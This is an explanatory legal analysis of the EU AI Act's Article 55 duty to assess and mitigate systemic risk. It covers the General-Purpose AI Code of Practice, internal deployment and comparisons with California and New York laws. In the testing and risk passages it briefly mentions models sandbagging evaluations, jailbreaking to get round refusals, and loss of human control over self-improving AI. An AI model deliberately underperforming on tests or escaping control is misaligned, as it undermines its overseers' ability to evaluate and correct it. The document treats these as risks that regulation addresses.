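# The EU AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk: what it requires and whether it can be enforced

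## What are the EU's rules for the most capable AI models?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its provisions concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, but Chapter V concerns the models inside those products. Article 55, in that chapter, places four duties on the companies behind the most capable models, including a duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. It does not specify how low a company must bring those risks.

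The difference between a model and a system matters throughout the Act. According to the European Commission, a model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. A chatbot, for example, is a system that includes the language model that generates its answers.

The AI Office, a part of the Commission set up in January 2024, supervises companies subject to Chapter V. It has no separate legal identity, and references to it in the Act are to the Commission, which takes the formal decisions. Only the Commission can enforce Chapter V, so national regulators cannot bring their own cases under it.

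### Models, providers and systemic risk

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. Because this definition gives developers nothing to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total for a training run is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. A model with a billion parameters, the values set during training, typically takes about 10^23 FLOP to train.

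The rule of thumb has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold may be general-purpose. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

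The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. It does not have to be European. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the Union, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. Using a model for an internal process also counts if the process is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. A firm that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and most fine-tuning takes far less.

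Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it.

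The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it refers to a chain of failures inside the banking system. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Carey (2025) notes that the Act extends it to harms that arise from a model's interaction with society, such as the erosion of democratic processes. He argues that the concept is mostly a placeholder for uncertainty about what these models will do, and that it leaves private companies to decide much of what it means. The Act's definition partly supports him, because it sets no threshold of probability or severity for "significant". The vagueness is less of a problem for deciding which models fall under the stricter rules, because that decision starts from a numerical threshold.

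### How a model comes under the stricter rules

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as a model with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, unless its provider shows otherwise, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That is a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for general-purpose models.

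Computation is useful as a test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its data, whereas nobody can determine a model's risks from a plan. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss models that it should catch. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. A Commission fact page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review", but it was still 10^25 in the Act as of 27 July 2026.

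The Commission can extend the rules to a dangerous model below the compute threshold by designating it. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, and how autonomously the model can act.

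Article 52 requires a provider to report a model within two weeks of when it meets the capability condition or when it becomes known that it will. This period can therefore start while the model is still in training. If the provider doesn't report the model and the Commission learns of it some other way, the Commission may designate it.

With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject this claim unless the provider substantiates it. On the European Commission's reading of the rules, the stricter duties apply from the day the model crosses the threshold, even while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If a model crossed the threshold on 1 March and the Commission ruled on 1 June, the duties would apply from 1 March whatever the decision. If the Commission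 accepted the arguments, the duties would end on the day the provider was told.

If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the provider can ask for a reassessment six months or more after the decision, but only if it gives new reasons. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

### The two sets of duties

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

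| Who | Duty | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| All providers | Keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request | 53(1)(a) |
| All providers | Give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits | 53(1)(b) |
| All providers | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs | 53(1)(c) |
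| All providers | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content | 53(1)(d) |
| Systemic risk only | Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave) | 55(1)(a) |
| Systemic risk only | Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources | 55(1)(b) |
| Systemic risk only | Track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay | 55(1)(c) |
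| Systemic risk only | Ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | 55(1)(d) |

Providers that release a model openly, with public parameters and a free licence, are exempt from the first two duties in the table. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, because once the parameters are public, anyone can run and alter the model, and the original developer can no longer withdraw it.

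The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks from a model's development, release and use. According to Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and keep assessing and mitigating its risks for as long as it exists. They can do this through, for example, risk-management policies, accountability processes and monitoring after release. A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot create a duty by itself.

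### How the rules came about

The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained none of these rules. It dealt with prohibited practices and with systems for high-risk uses. The proposal was already well advanced in the legislature when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A model that could draft contracts, write software and give medical advice was hard to fit into a law that set rules according to what a system was used for.

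The EU's two lawmaking bodies proposed different rules. The Council, which represents the national governments, wanted to extend the requirements for high-risk systems to "general purpose AI systems" once the Commission had adopted a further act. The European Parliament wanted the law itself to set requirements for what it called "foundation models". Neither proposed codes of practice.

In November 2023, during the closed final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper. They opposed subjecting foundation models to "un-tested norms" and urged "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which European standards might later complement. The final Act imposes binding duties rather than full self-regulation, but it lets providers use codes of practice to show that they meet those duties until a European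 standard exists. The three governments' paper is the most likely source of that idea, though there is no public record of the negotiations that would confirm it.

Under this arrangement, the Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it over several rounds of comment from providers, civil society, academics and governments. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns Article 55, which it turns into commitments on testing, risk management and reporting. The Commission and the member states have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

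### When the rules apply

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the timetable in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office offered to collaborate informally with providers and promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment in the Code as acting in good faith.

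Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For now, a company can offer a new model that must already meet all the duties alongside an older one that still has months to comply.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The change that drew the most attention delayed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendments did not change Articles 51 to 55. The Future of Privacy Forum think tank's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the deadline for older models is also unchanged.

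### Substantive and procedural duties

How much the Commission can do with its new powers depends on the kind of duty it is enforcing. A company meets a procedural duty by taking a step, such as testing, documenting, notifying or reporting, whatever the step reveals. It meets a substantive duty only if the model is safe enough or the mitigation is good enough.

Suppose a town requires restaurant cooks to log the refrigerator's temperature every morning and to keep the refrigerator at five degrees or below. A cook who finds it at eleven degrees and writes down eleven has followed the first rule but broken the second. An inspector can check the first rule by reading the log, but to check the second she needs a thermometer and the five-degree limit. If the town only required the refrigerator to be "adequately cold", she would have to defend her own idea of adequate against the cook's.

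The duties to notify the Commission of a model within two weeks and to report serious incidents require a provider to take specific actions. The duty to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity" is closer to requiring a result, but it doesn't define "adequate". The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is harder to classify. A provider assesses a risk by carrying out a procedure, but "mitigate" could mean either taking measures against the risk or actually reducing it. If it means reducing the risk, Article 55 gives no figure for how low the risk must be.

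## Does the law require safe models or only careful procedure?

The answer depends on how one reads Article 55(1)(b), which obliges a provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The provision covers risks from a model's development, release or use. No EU court has interpreted it yet, and specialists regard much of the surrounding chapter as unclear. The first scholarly commentary on the rules, the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law, appeared in April 2026. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, which concentrates on transparency and copyright, also found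 many unclear passages, tensions and contradictions.

### What the words cover

Assessing a risk means finding out how likely and how serious it is. The word "possible" means a provider must do this before anyone has proved that the model causes harm.

Article 3(65) limits "systemic risks" to those specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, which narrows the duty. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) point out in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that large-scale discrimination, manipulation and false output can come from many kinds of model. On a strict reading, a provider could treat such harms as outside Article 55 because a weaker model could cause them too. The words "at Union level" suggest that the risk must matter beyond one place or one group of customers, but the Act does not define them.

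The phrase "including their sources" extends the duty to the causes of a risk. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as one such source, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. A provider can remove a dangerous capability from the model, or keep it and limit who can use it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) describes restricted access as a typical mitigation where a model could make biological weapons easier to develop. ESM3 itself, a protein model, seems to fall outside the duty, because the paper finds no way to classify it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk under the current rules.

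The sentence also covers risks from "use", which includes what other people do with the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment that shows why testing before release cannot fully assess these risks. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its offices, and the business lost money. A later version, with improved models and oversight, did much better there. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, but the system's behaviour in Anthropic's offices was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

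"Mitigate" is the hardest word to interpret. In ordinary English, mitigating a risk means making it less likely or less severe, so documenting the risk is not enough. But almost any reduction counts. A provider that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9% would have mitigated the risk, though few people would call the model safe.

Neighbouring provisions say more about what mitigation must achieve:

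| Provision | Who must comply | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(5), AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" |
| Article 35, Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" |
| Article 55(1)(d), AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Cybersecurity must be at an "adequate level" |
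| Article 55(1)(b), AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | None stated |

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the requirements for high-risk systems, taken together, as an attempt to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Article 9(5) does not put a number on that level, but under it some remaining risks are too high. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets a standard for the measures instead of the remaining risk, but it requires them to be "effective", so a measure that does not work fails that standard.

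A lawyer could read the gap in Article 55(1)(b) in two opposite ways. One is that the legislature chose not to require acceptable risk here, since it knew how to do so in Article 9(5) of the same Act. The other is that the duty could be stricter than the platforms' duty, because it lacks the words "reasonable" or "proportionate" and so gives the provider no express excuse. Both arguments are weakened by the fact that the chapter's rules entered the Act late, in closed negotiations, and the drafters may not have compared the wording.

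### Result, conduct or process

Lawyers in France and some other European countries distinguish between promising a result and promising an effort. A courier who loses a parcel has broken the contract however careful he was. A surgeon whose patient dies has not necessarily done anything wrong, because she promised only to operate with proper skill. Regulations often impose a third type of duty, which is to run a documented system for managing risk.

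A duty of result under Article 55(1)(b) would require the provider to reduce systemic risk to an acceptable level. A duty of conduct would require it to use the effort and skill of a competent provider working at the state of the art, meaning the best methods available at the time. A duty of process would require it to set up a risk management system, follow it and keep records.

Suppose a provider's new model might help an amateur to produce a dangerous virus. The three readings give different answers about whether the provider has broken the law:

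| What the provider does | Duty of result | Duty of conduct | Duty of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents the risk fully, then releases the model without safeguards | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| Applies the best known safeguards, but the risk stays unacceptably high | Breach | Probably no breach | No breach |
| Skips the assessment and releases a model that turns out to be harmless | No breach of the duty to mitigate | Breach | Breach |

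The best argument for a duty of result is that a provider has not mitigated a risk if its measures leave the risk unchanged. Article 1 of the Act also lists a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights among its aims, and a duty that a provider could meet while its model remained dangerous would serve that aim badly. Article 93 allows the Commission to request mitigation, or to have a model restricted or recalled. The Commission can request mitigation when it has a serious concern about systemic risk, which even perfect records would not remove.

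But this reading requires a level of acceptable risk, which has to come from Article 9(5). It also makes a provider answerable for harm that nobody could have prevented. That fits poorly with Article 101, which lets the Commission fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement. Negligence is a failure to take proper care, so the Commission could not fine a provider for such harm if it had taken every precaution a competent developer could take, even though the provider would be in breach.

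A workplace safety case supports the same reading. A 1989 EU directive obliges employers to "ensure" workers' safety and health, a stronger verb than the AI Act's "mitigate". British law limited the employer's duty to what was "reasonably practicable", and the Commission sued the United Kingdom over that limit. In 2007 the Court of Justice dismissed the action (Case C-127/05) and declined to read the directive as imposing liability without fault. The judgment does not decide the question for the AI Act, which is a different law, but it makes it harder to argue that "mitigate" requires providers to guarantee an outcome.

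Supporters of the procedural reading can cite Recital 114, whose first example of how to assess and mitigate systemic risks is putting in place "risk-management policies, such as accountability and governance processes". This reading also gives companies the most legal certainty. Under EU law, an authority can punish only under a rule whose meaning the person concerned could foresee, if necessary with legal advice, and fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can easily tell whether it has a policy and has followed it, but it may be unable to tell whether a regulator will think its model safe enough. Where there is no agreed way to measure a risk, requiring companies to look for it and record what they find is also a sensible first step.

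The recital does not fully support this reading, however. It introduces the policies with the words "for example", and its list also includes "taking appropriate measures along the entire model's lifecycle". It describes the duties as aimed at identifying and mitigating risks. The Act has separate provisions on technical documentation and incident reports, so the word "mitigate" would add little if the duty consisted only of policies and records. EU courts generally prefer a reading that gives a provision practical effect. The main difficulty with this reading, shown in the first row of the table, is that a provider could describe a grave danger accurately, do nothing about it and still comply.

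A duty of conduct avoids that outcome without guaranteeing perfect safety. Several parts of the Act support this reading. Recital 114 refers to "appropriate" measures, and Article 55(1)(a) requires model evaluations that reflect the state of the art. Article 56, on codes of practice, refers to measures that are proportionate to the systemic risks and take account of their severity and probability. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that the Code's safety chapter similarly holds signatories to the state of the art.

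This reading also gives a clear role to the principle of proportionality, under which EU law must not impose burdens beyond what its aims require. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting precautions to the severity and uncertainty of the risk, and draws on the "reasonably practicable" approach in safety regulation. In British law, that approach requires an employer to take a precaution unless the burden is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. Suppose a provider could spend €2 million a year on a filter that blocked most requests for help with dangerous viruses. It would have to do so, but it would not have to add a second filter that made the model ten times slower for everyone and stopped almost nothing more.

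The "state of the art" can include methods that outside researchers have shown to work but that no company has yet adopted. It does not have to mean what most companies do. If it did, weak safeguards would be lawful whenever all the companies had them. This is a serious concern because only a handful of companies build these models, so their habits could become the state of the art.

The second row of the table is a harder case because even the best known safeguards leave the risk unacceptably high. A provider that has done everything technically possible to make the model safer can still delay the release or limit access to a small group of vetted users. A competent provider would do so if the danger were grave enough. In the worst cases, a duty of conduct can therefore forbid a release, which brings it close to a duty of result.

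The sentence as a whole is best read as imposing a duty of conduct. This reading gives "mitigate" a meaning, fits the fault requirement for fines and does not depend on a level of acceptable risk borrowed from elsewhere. The duty is still substantive. However, this reading makes the law somewhat less certain. To prove a breach, the Commission would have to show what a competent provider would have done differently, and the evidence may be thin for a new kind of risk.

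### Carey's objection and the case for open wording

Under a duty of competent conduct, someone must decide what competence requires. Carey argues that, in practice, this will largely be the regulated companies. The criteria in Annex XIII help the Commission decide which models fall under the stricter rules, but they do not specify which risks a provider should look for or how to reduce them. The Act leaves that to codes of practice and technical standards, which providers help write, and then to the providers' own evaluations.

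Carey expects this arrangement to favour risks that engineers can measure. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so they can shape what counts as a systemic risk, and harms that are difficult to model may be left out. His example is a draft of the Code that required providers to consider a selected list of risks but listed risks to fundamental rights for "potential consideration". He adds that a code can let an industry develop its own morality, a concern another scholar had raised about online gambling. Because the example comes from a draft, it is better evidence of the pressures on the process than of the final Code's requirements.

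The usual reply is that a law on fast-changing technology needs open wording. An example from Carey supports this, although he uses it to make a different point. The EU once regulated the mesh size of fishing nets on the theory that letting small fish escape would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned this theory because taking the larger fish removed the ones most likely to produce large offspring. A rule that listed the approved safeguards for AI models could go out of date much faster.

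Gardhouse and colleagues give a second reason for flexibility. They argue that the Act tacitly assumes an AI product's risks stay fairly stable after release. AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps and use outside tools with little supervision, do not fit that assumption well. A duty to keep mitigating risks suits them better than a fixed checklist applied at release.

Carey accepts that general-purpose models need regulation and that rigid rules adapt badly, but he argues that very open rules also create uncertainty, because companies cannot anticipate what the law will require of them. This is a fair criticism of Article 55, because the legislature could have left the choice of safeguards open and still required the remaining risk to be acceptable, as it did for high-risk systems.

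The AI Act could also have named the risks. The Digital Services Act lists four categories for large platforms: illegal content, fundamental rights, civic debate and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. But a list would not end the argument. Hacker and colleagues also cite work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario showing that computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can model the same systemic risk in legitimate but incompatible ways, and that regulators have no principled way to choose between them.

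The EU is not unusual in starting with the provider's own assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions with the most developed legislation (the EU, South Korea, Japan and Kenya) put the duty to assess systemic risk mainly on providers. Across all twenty jurisdictions, however, 46% of the provisions on risk assessment gave the duty to a public authority, and about a third of those, ten provisions, were in the United Kingdom. Governments can therefore do some of this work themselves, though they would need access to the models and staff to test them.

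Carey is right that providers judge their risks first and that the Act gives them little guidance, but their judgement is not final. Article 55 imposes a binding duty, and EU courts ultimately decide what it means. A provider that defined systemic risk in a way that excluded an obvious one could be found in breach. The chance of that depends on whether the Commission can obtain the evidence to challenge the provider's definition.

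### Models before release and inside the company

The duty covers risks from "development", and under Recital 114 providers should evaluate a model before first placing it on the market. But under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) has a similar exception, and according to Recital 97 the duties should apply "once" the models are on the market.

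One way to reconcile these provisions is to read the duty as binding only once a model is released, but covering risks that arose during development. A company that releases a model must be able to show that it dealt properly with those risks, so it cannot wait until after the launch to start its assessment. If it abandons the model before release, the exclusion in Article 2(8) applies and the company has no duties under Article 55.

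This solution leaves a gap before a model's release. Suppose thieves copy a powerful model from a company's servers two months before its planned release. The harm comes from the model's development, which Article 55(1)(b) mentions, but the company could argue that the duty to mitigate did not yet apply. Article 52 suggests otherwise, since it can require a provider to notify the Commission while a model is still in training, and notification would be of limited use if the Commission could not act on it until release. But a duty to notify does not necessarily imply a duty to mitigate, and the text does not settle whether the duty to mitigate applies before release.

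Companies also use finished models internally without selling them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. He also cites a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the most capable internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Companies can use internal models to build the next generation, and Pistillo worries that AI systems could speed up their own improvement until people can no longer understand or control the result.

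Article 2(1)(a) makes it difficult to regulate general-purpose models that companies use only internally. It applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. On a plain reading, a company that uses a model only internally has not placed it on the market.

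Pistillo's main reply relies on the difference between models and systems. A company's staff can do little with a model until someone builds it into a system. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. So if an American developer gives its Dublin engineers an internal coding assistant built on an unreleased model, it has put a system into service in the Union. The model would then count as placed on the market, and Article 55 would apply if it had systemic risk.

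Pistillo also considers a broader argument based on the Act's definition of making a model available, which is supplying it for distribution or use on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. A business that supplies a model to its own staff is arguably engaged in such an activity. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and finds the argument from Recital 97 more persuasive.

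That argument also has a weakness, because its decisive step comes from a recital, which cannot create a duty by itself. The same recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. A developer could plausibly argue that its research assistant is such a process, and the Commission could just as plausibly answer that research on the next commercial model is essential to the company's products.

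Article 2(6) adds another exception, for models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A company that uses a model for research but plans to sell it later will struggle to claim that research was its only purpose. The claim is stronger if the company built the model only to help its researchers and never intends to sell it.

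Pistillo concludes that the Act could apply to internal use of a model or system unless the company developed and deployed it only for scientific research, and that the Act arguably does not cover development work before internal use. This is a reasonable reading of the provisions together. The case for applying the Act is strongest where staff in the EU use the model. If only staff in California use it, the developer has not put the system into service in the Union. Article 2(1)(c) covers AI systems outside the EU whose output people use inside it, so sending the results to a European office might bring the system under the Act. But that provision does not mention models, and Article 55 applies only to models.

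### What Article 55 adds to American state laws

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, is clearer about internal use. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from the "internal use" of their models (quoted in Pistillo). A Californian regulator therefore does not need to determine whether a model used internally is on the market.

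SB 53 also defines the harm it covers more precisely. It defines a catastrophic risk mainly by how much harm a single incident could cause: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Article 3(65) of the AI Act gives no such figures. Its definition covers more kinds of harm, but providers will find it harder to identify its limits.

SB 53 and Article 55 differ mainly in what counts as a breach. SB 53 prescribes the topics a developer's framework must cover, but lets the developer decide most of what it will do about them. The developer must then do what its framework says. Suppose the framework promises a filter on dangerous biology questions and a review of that filter every December. In February, users discover an easy way around the filter. If the developer waits until December to act, it has probably still followed its framework. If Article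 55 imposes a duty of conduct, the same delay would probably be a breach, because a competent provider would not leave a known flaw unfixed for ten months.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter rule. Its June 2025 version of the RAISE Act prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Unlike Article 55, that version named a level of risk, however loosely, and forbade release above it. Later amendments, which the legislature agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Both laws now rely mainly on developers to set their own safety commitments and keep them. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate the risk itself, which a provider can fail to do even if it keeps every commitment it has made.

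## What must a provider do, write down and report?

Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter agree to meet Article 55 by keeping ten commitments. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only this chapter of the three, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains the commitments, detailed measures, deadlines and appendices.

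Suppose a company called Norda has signed the chapter and is training a large language model, Heron, which it plans to release in the EU on 3 May 2027. On 1 February it notifies the Commission that Heron will pass the compute threshold. The Act sets the time limit for that notification, and the Code's first deadline runs from the day Norda sends it.

### The Framework

Norda has four weeks from the notification, until 1 March, to confirm its Framework, which means getting it approved under the company's own procedures. It must also confirm the Framework at least two weeks before the release. This second deadline is the earlier one only when a company notifies the Commission less than six weeks before release. Norda must give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of confirming it.

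The Framework describes how Norda manages systemic risk across all its models. It must state when the company will run extra tests during a model's life, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards each risk tier requires, and who is responsible. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to release a model.

The required items include a forecast, for each risk with tiers, of when Norda will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. A single company may forecast badly, so the Code lets providers draw on joint estimates. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs, has discussed how to combine companies' estimates into an industry-wide view.

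The Framework must be "state-of-the-art". The Code's glossary sets that standard above "best practice", which it defines as the methods that providers accept as the best available.

Norda must review the Framework within 12 months of Heron's release, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework no longer works or that staff are not following it. The review covers whether the Framework suits the company's models and whether the company has followed it. Norda must record any departures from the Framework and the reasons for them.

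### Finding the risks

While Heron is still in training, Norda runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example each time the computation used so far doubles. Before release it must complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers repeat this process until every identified risk is acceptable.

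Norda must always assess four specified risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables an attack or accident, for example by making it much easier for an amateur to obtain a weapon.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
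- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Norda must also look for other risks. It starts by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, threats to privacy, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Norda then checks each risk against the Act's definition of systemic risk. It also considers features that make a risk worse, such as speed or irreversibility, and the risk's possible sources, which include what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how many people use it.

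Suppose some of Heron's early testers become emotionally dependent on it. The Code lists public mental health as an example, so Norda must consider the risk. If much weaker chatbots cause the same dependence, Norda could conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it. That conclusion would be harder to defend if Heron's conversational skill made dependence far more common. Either way, Norda must describe in its Model Report how it looked for such risks, so the AI Office can question the conclusion.

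For each risk that remains, Norda writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. These guide the tests that follow.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

Civil-society groups objected that fundamental rights got too little weight in the Code's third draft, of March 2025, which made it optional to consider risks to those rights. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, points out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the draft's list of selected risks omitted discrimination and harm to privacy, though Recital 110 of the Act mentions both. A joint letter that CDT (2025) published adds that an optional list does not show where an investigation should start, and that this makes the Code a poor model for later technical standards.

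*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commissioner responsible for technology, argues on legal grounds that once a model falls under the stricter rules, its provider must assess every systemic risk the model may pose, including risks to fundamental rights, without a further test of severity.

The drafters changed the text but kept risks to fundamental rights off the mandatory list. Under the final Code, signatories "will draw upon" examples that include risks to privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression, so they can no longer ignore these risks. The description of harmful manipulation also mentions fundamental rights. But discrimination and mass surveillance, for example, are not among the four specified risks.

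The distinction also affects how strictly a provider must judge a risk. Norda must set measurable risk tiers for the four specified risks, but it can use other criteria for the rest if tiers do not suit them. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* criticised the third draft for making tiers mandatory only for selected risks.

The drafters' statement on the final Code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, suggests a reason for their choice. They regarded the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the Act's definition, and they urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to those capabilities. The statement does not answer the critics directly or mention fundamental rights.

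That reason justifies leaving out harms that weaker models cause just as easily, but not all risks to rights. For instance, a very capable model might identify thousands of anonymous government critics from their writing style, which weaker models could not do reliably. Under the final Code, a provider should find such a risk through its own search, but it must assess the risk of cyberattacks in every case.

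### Testing the model and estimating the risk

Norda now has to estimate how likely each risk is and how severe the harm would be. For the biological risk, it might review the scientific literature and interview virologists. It could then run a human uplift study, which compares how well people complete a task with and without the model. It would use the results to work out which steps towards a weapon Heron makes easier.

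Test results must be accurate within the test, indicate how the model behaves outside it, and be reproducible. Testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, using at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it. They must also guard against sandbagging, where the model deliberately performs badly. They should have access to any version of Heron with few or no safeguards.

The team also needs enough time, staff and computing power. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. If Norda finishes training Heron at the start of April, tests of that length will leave little time to spare before the May launch.

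The Code is less strict about the final estimate. Norda can express a risk as a range of probabilities and costs in euros, or as "moderate". This flexibility makes sense where there is too little evidence to support numbers, but it means the AI Office may be unable to compare two companies' estimates.

Under Commitment 4, Norda then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has set itself. It may proceed only if they are.

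### Safety and security measures

Commitment 5 requires safeguards against harm from the model's behaviour or misuse. The Code suggests several but doesn't require any particular one. Its examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting early access to vetted users. The safeguards Norda chooses must be robust enough against attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaking, which means phrasing requests to get round a model's refusals.

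The right choice depends on how Norda releases the model. A filter on Norda's servers can block dangerous requests if users reach Heron only through those servers, but if Norda publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model without the filter.

Commitment 6, on theft and unauthorised access, is more concrete. Norda must define a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, and outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and substantial attack infrastructure. Norda must plan for a hostile state's intelligence service, which could do far more, only if it expects one to attack.

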